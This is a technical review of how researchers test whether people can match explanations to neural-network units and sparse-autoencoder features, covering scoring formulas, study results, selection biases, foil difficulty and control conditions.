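Suppose that 70% of the map lies below its average activation, so m = 0.7. A click on a spot more active than 91% of the map scores 0.85, and a click on a spot more active than 35% of it scores 0.25. A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5 on any map.

Colin and colleagues call this 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks don't always average 0.5. With m = 0.7, 70% of random clicks fall below the map's average and score a mean of 0.25. The other 30% score a mean of 0.75, so the overall mean is 0.40. Random clicks would average 0.50 if half the map lay below its average. The formula therefore doesn't put all features on quite the same scale, and it scores features that are active in only a small area slightly too low.

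The second task asks participants to describe the feature in a few words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues first called this measure nameability and later renamed it semanticity. Its plausibility score uses CLIP, a model that can compare text with images, to measure how similar the description is to small crops around the feature's strongest response. These scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 when descriptions are paired with pictures of a different feature. Its agreement score uses a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

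### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues applied these tasks to six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from huge collections of images. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

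Colin and colleagues chose comparable features by taking one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and finding the three autoencoder features that mattered most to each network's classification of it. This gave them between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. Participants had to get at least four of six practice questions right and pass all four attention checks. Of about 440 people, 377 qualified, and they gave about 13,400 answers.

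The table shows median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100. The second localizability column shows the same clicks rescored using heat maps from a different method.

| Network | Localizability | With other heat maps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
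| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The size of the gap is less certain, because ViT-B beats DINOv3 on localizability by 6.4 points with the original heat maps but by only 1.4 with the other heat maps. The comparison may also favour the networks that learned from labels, because the features tested were those that mattered most for sorting photographs into labelled categories.

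Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement. This fits Hase and Bansal's earlier finding that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped them.

### What predicts the scores?

How well a network classified images, divided them into regions (segmentation) or grouped the parts of an object did not significantly predict how interpretable it was. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six networks, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and segmentation performance was not significant, so a negative relationship remains possible.

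The best predictor was locality, or how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measure it on each heat map with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if the activation is the same everywhere and 1 if it is all in one pixel. Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

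Unsurprisingly, people find it easier to point at a feature that is active in one small place. The correlation with plausibility is more interesting, because writing a description doesn't require pointing at anything.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between concentrated activation and matching scores. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units and Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole networks. Participants in the newer study also saw heat maps, which make a small, concentrated feature much easier to spot.

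The other predictor was a model's agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one set of human judgements, its correlations with the three scores were about 0.85. On another set they were between 0.6 and 0.71, and none was significant. Agreement about fine details, such as which butterflies look alike, did not predict the scores.

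Colin and colleagues report 27 correlations between the three scores and various properties of the networks. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for that many tests. That standard is probably too strict because the three scores overlap so much, but both predictors need testing on more networks. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. This offers some further support for locality as a predictor, though the two models may differ in other ways that matter.

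### What the scores measure

Zimmermann and colleagues defend the two-option task by saying that it "closely mirrors" how researchers study units in practice. A researcher looks at the images that activate a unit most, guesses what they have in common, and expects the unit to respond to new images with the same property. Raters follow much the same steps. The main difference is that raters are given two candidates and a guarantee that exactly one is right, and researchers have neither.

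A different task might give different results, and better explanations might make the same units easier to understand. Matching tests on single units also assume that individual units are the right things to study. If a network spreads a feature over many units, those units could score low even though the feature itself is understandable.

Borowski and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for less extreme images, and that the task is only one way to measure how informative an explanation is. In the dictionary study, Colin and colleagues say they measure visual coherence, or how reliably people recognize a common pattern in a unit's top images and find it again in new ones.

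People can pick up a pattern slightly different from the one the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably all show birds, so a rater couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. A rater who decides on "birds" can still do well on the matching test, just as one given "animal" could for the "pets" neuron. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the image, for example by covering the feathers, and see how the activation changes.

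## How well do people match explanations to features in language models?

Few studies have tested people on language model features, and they are much smaller than the image studies. In one, people picked the odd one out of five texts 64% of the time. In another, people read a description and picked the right text out of two between 62% and 87% of the time, depending on the source of the description.

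### Finding the word that doesn't belong

The odd-one-out format began with topic models, which learn themes from a collection of documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, and researchers usually treat the most probable words as the theme. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether other people could see the theme too. The test added an intruder to a topic's five most probable words. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Most people can find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they have to guess, and will be right one time in six.

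Eight crowd workers answered each question. One topic, from a collection of New York Times articles, had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. They saw a clear theme, but it didn't quite match the topic the model had learned.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words in new documents, which was how researchers usually judged topic models, but it scored worst on the human tests. This may be partly because it links related topics, so an intruder could come from a topic very close to the one shown and be harder to spot.

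A topic can have a coherent list of words and still be assigned to the wrong documents, so Chang and colleagues tested the assignments separately. Workers saw a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, and had to find the one that the model hadn't assigned to it. They tended to agree with the model on an encyclopedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not on one about books, which covered history, science and commerce.

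*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) applied word intrusion to features much closer to those of today's language models. Subramanian and colleagues started with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300. Individual positions in these lists rarely mean anything to a person. For example, the top words for one position in GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, included "robes", "tito", "aviation" and "dioceses". They trained a sparse autoencoder to turn each list into a longer one of 1,000 numbers, most of them zero. One of the new positions had the top words "theorem", "mathematical", "mathematician" and "equations".

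For each position tested, three crowd workers tried to pick out one intruder shown with the top four words, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, one of their answers was chosen at random. The test used a sample of 300 positions for each set of embeddings, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Starting embeddings | Original | Earlier sparse method | Sparse autoencoder |
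|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The advantage over the original embeddings is too large to be luck. The comparison with the earlier sparse method is harder to interpret, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned their own method partly on an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgement, but ran the earlier one with its recommended settings. Majority voting also raises the scores. If all questions were equally hard and the workers made independent mistakes, 68% and 75% would correspond to about 57% and 62% for a single worker.

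On the original GloVe positions, at least two of the three workers chose the same word 76% of the time, but the final answer was right only 23% of the time. So two or more workers agreed on a wrong word on at least 53% of the questions, compared with about 42% if they had chosen at random. Evidently, people sometimes find the same theme in a word list even when that theme has little to do with the unit. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a unit.

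A high score doesn't show that a unit is useful to the model either. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a list with one position for every word in the vocabulary would be very easy to interpret but would work much worse in practice.

Word intrusion is still in use. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto test of interpretability for embeddings. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) applies it to topic models and lists the cost of human raters as one of the main obstacles.

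### Four texts and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose replaced the words with short texts because many language model features respond to several words in a passage rather than just one. They studied SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on four of its layers, and tested people on 105 features.

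Each text is 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, or deciles, from weakest to strongest. For each intruder, they picked a decile at random and drew all four activating texts from it.

Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves. They didn't know which decile a question came from, and they mixed the features so that they would rarely see the same one several times in a row. The right answers came from recorded activations, so they couldn't mark themselves generously. But other people might do worse, because Paulo and Belrose had designed the test, knew how the highlighting worked, and answered 10 to 20 questions on most features, which gave them a chance to learn what a feature responds to.

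People found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The average seems fairly stable, since an earlier version of the study with 56 features found 65%. The scores for single features are much less certain. On 15 questions, a feature with a true score of 64% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 88%.

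Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the clearest features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, so their patterns were not confined to a few extreme examples.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five texts activate the feature and the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature detects only one thing, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and nobody should be able to find the intruder. They gave this task to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which found a weak intruder among strong examples 51% of the time. It found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. This may be because the strong example looks like the most typical of the group, so one of the weak ones seems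 out of place. The strong and weak examples of many features therefore differ visibly, and a description based on the strongest ones may not fit the rest.

### Can a language model replace the raters?

Paulo and Belrose also gave the original intruder test to Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 50 questions per feature. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.83, where 1 would mean that people and Claude ranked all the features in the same order. People usually scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose consider this a good sign because it suggests that Claude isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

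Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, was a poor substitute for human raters. It found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.52. The human raters also differed from each other. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. These correlations are rough because each feature had only three to five questions.

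A correlation of 0.83 means that people and Claude find mostly the same features easy. That is a good reason to use Claude to rank thousands of features, but it doesn't show that either has identified what a feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose also tested a small embedding model, which only measures how similar texts are, by checking whether each feature's activating texts were more similar to one another than to inactive texts. The embedding model's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ones, which rose to 0.78 after some extra training on features from a different language model. So a program that only compares texts can predict fairly well which features people will find easy.

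Other researchers have compared language model raters with people on different tasks. For *C²R* (2026), three people predicted whether texts would activate features of Gemma 2 2B, with 30 features and 450 predictions per person. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. This could happen if most of the texts were easy, because raters would then agree on nearly all of them and the scores would depend on a few hard cases.

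Some newer matching tests use language models instead of people. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model gets evidence about a feature and picks its description from a list of ten. In another task, the model gets a description and ten texts, and has to pick the five that match. The five incorrect texts strongly activate other units, so the model can't rule them out just for looking like filler. Random guessing would get all five right once in 252 attempts on average.

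### A test of the feature or of its explanation?

Paulo and Belrose deliberately left out written explanations. When a language model describes a feature, the description's score depends on how many examples the model was given, how they were highlighted, how the instructions were worded and how long the description could be. A low score could mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the description missed the pattern.

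Their definition of interpretability doesn't require a description either. In the earlier version of their paper, a feature is interpretable if a person can "intuitively" understand its meaning and so tell activating texts from others. The published version drops understanding and requires only that a person can tell the texts apart without producing an explanation.

The published definition is easier to test but less demanding. Paulo and Belrose illustrate their method with a feature for units of measurement, which is active on phrases such as "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat". A rater who thinks the feature is only about weight will still correctly reject a text about walking a dog.

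Labelling the measurement feature "cooking" would not change its intruder score. The score is still useful for deciding whether a feature is worth describing. When a feature scores well on the intruder test but its description scores badly in a matching test, the problem is probably the description. When both scores are low, the feature may have no pattern that people can see.

### Five sources of descriptions, fifty features

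*SAEExplainer* trains a language model to describe features, and its human study tests such descriptions. The model takes a feature's direction as input and writes several candidate descriptions. A second model writes short texts based on each candidate, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. They then train the first model to prefer descriptions whose texts activate the feature strongly over plausible-sounding ones whose texts activate it less.

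Three raters each judged 50 features, choosing between an activating text and a foil of similar meaning. The researchers hid which method had produced each description and randomized the order of the features and texts.

The alternatives tested included Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, and Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. Neuronpedia's default descriptions came from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, so the researchers also used descriptions by newer GPT and Claude models. The last column applies the correction for guessing described earlier.

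| Source of description | Average correct out of 50 | Raw score | Guess-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.67 | 87% | 0.75 |
| Claude | 40.67 | 81% | 0.63 |
| GPT | 37.33 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% | 0.27 |
| Neuronpedia (default) | 31.00 | 62% | 0.24 |

Three raters and 50 features are enough to show that people score higher with *SAEExplainer*'s descriptions than with Neuronpedia's default ones or by guessing. Both conclusions hold even if the raters always gave the same answers, which would leave only 50 independent results per method. The 87% score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if all 150 answers were independent, and about 9 if only 50 were.

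The lead over Claude, 9 answers out of 150, is much less certain. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Comparing the two methods feature by feature might show whether the lead is real, but that can't be done from the published averages. The lowest score in the table, 31 out of 50, isn't clearly better than guessing if the raters' answers were highly correlated.

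One of the researchers' examples suggests why the default descriptions did so badly. A feature of Gemma 2 9B responds to code in the Dart programming language. *SAEExplainer*'s description names Dart and some of its components, while Neuronpedia's mentions only web development and programming in general. A text about HTML, written to fit Neuronpedia's description, did not activate the feature. The general description therefore wouldn't help someone choose between Dart code and HTML in a matching question.

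The study is less good at detecting descriptions that are too narrow. The right answer was always a text with high activation, so a description that covered only a feature's strongest uses would score just as well as a complete one. The study also didn't have anyone answer the questions without a description, so it doesn't show directly how many could be solved from the texts alone.

### When people write the texts themselves

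In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 24 AI experts at their own institution to read a description of a feature and write their own test phrases, rather than choose from options. The experts wrote three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that wouldn't. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. The study used 12 features of GPT-2, an older language model, all with accurate descriptions.

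Boggust and colleagues compared explanations in ordinary English with explanations in a more formal notation. A feature for times followed by "p.m.", for example, becomes [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]. People did at least as well with the notation as with English on 9 of the 12 features. With so few features, this is only weak evidence that the notation is better.

One feature responds to variants of the phrase "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, since nobody in the sentence is anticipating anything, but it activated the feature strongly. Another participant took a description of times in the "p.m." format to mean any time in the evening, and left out "p.m.". A matching test would probably not have revealed either misreading,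 because a typical foil contains neither the phrase nor a time of day.

When people write texts to match a description, two accurate descriptions of the same feature can score differently. One feature responds to days of the week in full sentences. Many people who saw it described in the notation wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The longer English description prompted longer phrases and scored better.

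People also struggle to recognize near misses that they didn't write themselves. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new texts to fit features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, and some of these texts failed to activate the feature. Human raters compared 62 of the failures with real activating examples, without knowing which kind of text they were judging, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable". Texts that did activate the feature got that rating 83% of the time. The study used only 102 texts, including controls, so this difference means very little. If a matching test used such failures as foils, raters would have almost no basis for rejecting them.

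## How much of a high score comes from the choice of examples and foils?

The researcher who designs a matching test chooses the units, the query examples, the foils and the explanations. Each choice can make the right answer more obvious without making the explanation more faithful. In one experiment with photographs, people scored about 60% or about 99% on the same two networks, depending only on which units the researchers had picked.

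### Picking the units

Researchers who publish pictures of what a unit responds to often choose units with clear pictures. This cherry-picking can give readers the impression that the whole network is that easy to understand. Borowski and colleagues tested whether it affects matching scores. Their first experiment included 36 random channels and nine hand-picked ones, most of which other researchers had identified as particularly interpretable in an earlier overview. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59 for photographs and p = 0.18 for synthetic images).

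This doesn't rule out a moderate effect. When Borowski and colleagues analysed photographs and synthetic images together, the advantage of the hand-picked channels became significant (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect is small, but nine channels are too few to measure it well. Suppose scores vary between channels with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the pilot study for the nine-network comparison. The standard error of the difference between nine channels and 36 is then

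√(15²/9 + 15²/36) ≈ 5.6 points

and the 95% margin is about 11 points either way, so a true advantage of ten points could easily go unnoticed. With photographs there was also little room for improvement, because the average was already 92%. The significance tests compared the ten participants' scores, so they show whether other people would find these nine channels easier, but not whether another hand-picked set would be easier too.

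A researcher who deliberately picks units for their expected scores can do much more. To show this, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, wrote a program that answers matching questions by comparing images. For a query photograph q, let D(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If a is the right answer and b is the foil, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

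p = σ(α[D(a) − D(b)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the earlier human data. A unit's predicted score is the average of p over 20 questions.

They calculated this score for all the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The predicted averages were 99% for the easiest units in both networks, and 63% and 59% for the hardest. When 236 crowd workers took the test, their scores came close to the predictions, and random units from the earlier study scored between the easiest and hardest. The networks, the type of explanation and the format were the same for all three groups of units, so a score of 99% means little unless the researcher also reports how the units were chosen.

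Even a seemingly neutral selection rule can change the scores. Researchers often study the features that matter most to a language model, for example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared the 100 most important features with 100 random ones in each of eight language models. They measured importance by setting a feature to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. One language model then wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to rate how likely various texts were to activate it. The score is the probability that the rater gives an activating text a higher rating than an inactive one, which is also the share of two-option questions it would get right.

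In GPT-2, the score was 47% for the most important features and 75% for random ones. When the two language models swapped roles, the gap narrowed, with scores of 67% and 71%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important features scored slightly higher than the random ones. Delisle and Tan attribute the low scores to the fact that, in some models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in a layer's activity. The autoencoder rebuilds this direction from a somewhat arbitrary set of features, most of which don't reappear when it is retrained. Removing one of these features can do a lot of damage even if the feature has no clear meaning.

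### Less extreme query examples

In the nine-network study, the right answer always came from the 200 photographs, out of more than a million, that activated the unit most. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme photographs on two of the networks, ResNet-50 and its web-trained version. They took the right answer from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the foil from the corresponding point at the low end. The reference images stayed the same.

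With photographs as the explanation, scores dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic images, people were already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test the harder levels. They conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

They describe the move to the 99th percentile as a slight increase in difficulty, but in a collection this large, more than 10,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. The drop therefore means that an 80% score for the most extreme photographs is weak evidence of how people would do on the many thousands that activate the unit fairly strongly, though it doesn't mean that understanding disappears just beyond the top 200.

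Scores fell for almost every unit, but by different amounts. Units that people found easy with extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones, so a researcher can't use the easy test to find the units that people understand more broadly. Some of this variation is probably chance, because 30 answers per unit leave a margin of error of about 14 points on a score of 80%. Because of a sampling mistake, only 63 units were tested at every difficulty level. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the analysis with just those units and found the same decline.

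Zimmermann and colleagues also considered whether the harder questions were unfair. If a unit responded very strongly to dogs and less strongly to wheels, the reference photographs would all show dogs, and a rater could not know that a photograph of a wheel was the right answer. A chart of that unit's activations might show a separate peak for each kind of image. They plotted the activations of 15 random units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly each time, so they expect strong and moderate activations to reflect similar behaviour.

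This check is useful but not conclusive. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the networks in the harder experiment. Two groups of images can also produce a single peak if their activations overlap enough. For example, an equal mixture of two normal curves with the same spread has only one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. If a unit did respond to both dogs and wheels, the question would be unfair to the rater, but the low score would still correctly show that the explanation had left out the wheels.

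Raters can make errors on the harder test because the explanation is incomplete or because the pattern is present but hard to see, and the test can't distinguish the two. For example, a unit for stripes may respond moderately to a photograph with a small striped cushion in one corner. A rater who has correctly understood the unit could still overlook the cushion.

### A recipe or a contract

Suppose a feature responds to citations of earlier court cases, but its description is "legal language". A rater sees a passage from a judgment, which activates the feature, and a recipe for lentil soup, which doesn't. The rater correctly picks the judgment. If the recipe is replaced with a rental contract that cites no cases, the contract doesn't activate the feature either, but both texts now contain legal language, so the description gives no reason to prefer one. The rater will be right about half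 the time, or less if the contract sounds more legal than the judgment. With the description "citations of court cases", the rater would get both questions right.

Random foils rarely expose this kind of mistake. If 2% of the texts that don't activate the feature are legal ones, a rater who relies on "legal language" will score about 99% on two-option questions. A test with 20 questions has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of containing no legal foil. But if the feature responds only to case citations, and only one legal text in ten contains one, the description is wrong about 90% of legal texts.

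Delisle and Tan measured the effect of harder foils in their study of eight language models. They first compared texts that activated a feature with random texts that didn't, and then with texts that didn't activate it but did activate another feature with a similar direction. The activating texts came from all levels of activation, not just the top. The table shows averages over the eight models, expressed as the equivalent score on two-option questions.

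| Features | Description written by | Texts rated by | Random foils | Foils from a similar feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Qwen | Mistral | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| Random | Mistral | Qwen | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| Most important | Qwen | Mistral | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| Most important | Mistral | Qwen | 69.2% | 63.5% |

For random features, the score fell in every model, by between 4 and 16 points. In the first row, the guess-corrected score fell from 0.58 to 0.35, so about 40% of the apparent success depended on easy foils. The raters were language models, and the loss could be larger or smaller for people. Features with similar directions may also respond to quite different texts, so some of the "harder" foils may not have been very hard.

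Descriptions that fit many features are common, even when people write them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. The labellers' notes suggest that these features weren't all alike, since some were active in algebra or scientific text and others in several languages.

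McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Singling out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice between about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). Ordinary scoring can't detect this ambiguity, because two features that have the same label and are active on the same test texts must get the same score, however much they differ on other texts.

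The 82.1% figure may not hold for a whole dictionary, because many of the labelled features came from the same areas of grammar. A label can also be true of every feature that shares it, even though it doesn't tell them apart. For example, several features may all respond to plural nouns.

In the photograph task, the foil is easy for a different reason. It comes from the very bottom of the ranking, so raters can sometimes use the elimination described earlier. A foil from the middle of the ranking would make that harder.

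### Explanations that depend on the dataset

Researchers also choose which explanation to test. Suppose a method produces five useless descriptions of each unit, and the researcher tries each one on 20 two-option questions. The descriptions will average 50%, but the best of the five will score about 63% on average. If the researcher reports only the best score, a useless description will seem modestly successful. The usual solution is to choose the best description with one set of questions and test it with another.

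When the explanation is a set of top examples, it also depends on the collection they came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at neurons in its last layer. Among sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and some of those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

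To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction in the layer's activity, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

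Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the top ten sentences along almost any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each. The annotators' imagination also contributed. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found only 23 in 40 sets.

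"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" doesn't include a matching test, but it suggests how one could go wrong. If both the reference and the query examples came from Quora, raters could match questions about songs very accurately and conclude that neuron 221 is about songs. If the examples all came from Wikipedia, raters could just as well conclude that it is about historical events. Random directions might also get high scores, although there is no reason to think the model treats them as meaningful units.

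The neurons may still have been meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose, sometimes in all four collections. Patterns that hold in every collection may therefore exist, but a neuron's top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

One response is to draw the examples from a more varied collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and studied neurons that promote a particular next word. It argues that such neurons should behave more consistently, and that a pattern is more meaningful when the top examples come from at least two datasets. This helps, but two datasets is a weak requirement, and a varied collection doesn't guarantee varied top examples. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached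 its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

### The case for easy questions

Using extreme examples is defensible. Borowski and colleagues chose them to estimate an upper bound on how much an explanation can help. If people can't match an explanation to a unit's clearest examples, they will probably do no better with ordinary ones, so a low score is informative. An easy test can also fairly compare types of explanation, as long as the questions are the same. People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images under conditions meant to show both at their best.

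On this view, the test checks a necessary condition. An explanation of what activates a unit should at least fit the unit's strongest examples, and one that doesn't is wrong or too hard for people to use. But an explanation can fit those examples and still be unfaithful.

The upper bound is also only approximate, because a unit's strongest examples may be atypical. In the Quora collection, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the most unusual 1% of sentences made up 48% of the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. A correct explanation of one of these neurons might be easier to match to more typical sentences. For photographs, the assumption that the strongest examples are the easiest to match seems to hold fairly well, since scores fell for almost every unit when the examples became less extreme.

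### Making the choices fairer

Random sampling is the simplest protection against cherry-picking, but researchers still have to decide how to draw the sample. Convolutional networks, such as GoogLeNet, usually have more units in their later layers, so a simple random sample would mostly contain late units. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore picked layers first, then units within them. They calculated that they would need about 86 units per network to reliably detect a difference of 10 points, and used 84 so that the questions would divide evenly among participants. A researcher who cares about particular units can still test them, preferably alongside a random group, as Delisle and Tan did.

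Query examples should come from several levels of activation, with a separate score for each, because a single average could hide that an explanation works perfectly at the highest level and not at all at lower ones. The explanation can also be based on examples from a wider range. Delisle and Tan gave the model that wrote the descriptions up to ten of the strongest texts, plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range.

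For foils, McCann proposes a method called discrimination scoring. The researcher first finds the features, perhaps eight, that overlap most with the tested feature in the texts that activate them. For each of these neighbours, the researcher collects texts that activate only the tested feature and texts that activate only the neighbour. A rater then rates how well the texts fit the tested feature's description, and the score is how often the tested feature's text gets the higher rating. A description that fits both features equally well, such as "plural nouns", should score about 50%.

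McCann hasn't tried this with raters and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary score. It also can't compare two features that are always active together, because no text would activate only one of them. Similar foils can be too hard to tell from the right answer, so a sensible test would include both random and similar foils and report the scores separately.

McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a description's score by the number of features that share it. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even if the label were true of all 101 features. It penalises labels for not being unique, which is a different problem from being unfaithful.

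Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets to guard against the BERT illusion. A matching test could take its reference examples from one dataset and its query examples from another. An explanation of neuron 221 based on Quora, "questions about the meaning of songs", would then have to work on Wikipedia, where it would be little help.

A high score is more convincing if the researcher makes all these choices before seeing any results. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel calculated which units would be easy or hard before crowd workers saw them, so the results couldn't influence the grouping. A test can still be easy when the choices are fixed in advance, since a researcher can commit to obvious foils such as recipes. Readers therefore need to see the selection rules and some of the questions, as well as the score.

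## Does the explanation help, or would people have answered correctly without it?

Suppose raters read descriptions of language model features and, for each feature, choose which of two texts activates it. They get 85% right, and a second group that answers the same questions without the descriptions gets 82% right. The descriptions raised accuracy by only 3 points, even though the first group scored 35 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

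The second group could do this well if, for example, one text in each pair was about something specific, like a court ruling, and the other was bland. People would soon learn from the practice questions to pick the specific one. Real raters usually have some cue to go on, which the guess rate doesn't account for.

The control group's score is a better baseline. The gain, the measure of usefulness mentioned earlier, is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. Here it is 85% − 82% = 3 percentage points. Explanations that raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on harder questions would have a lower raw score but a gain five times as large.

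Small gains are also hard to measure. With 200 independent answers in each group, a score of 85% is far above guessing, but the 95% margin of error on the 3-point gain is about 7 points. Narrowing it to 3 points would take nearly 1,200 answers per group, or more if answers about the same unit are correlated.

In the photograph task, people without reference images scored close to 50%, so nearly all the accuracy above 50% came from seeing those images. In most of the careful studies of control conditions, however, people predict a whole model's output rather than one unit's activation. The same reasons for using controls apply to both tasks, but the results may not carry over.

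### Predictions before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal had students predict the outputs of two classifiers. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a student who ignored it and always recognised the true sentiment would have predicted about 81% of its outputs correctly. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose examples so that each classifier was wrong on half of them.

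Students took two tests. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. They never saw explanations for the examples they had to predict, because many would have revealed the output. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the classifier's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the classifier's output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it.

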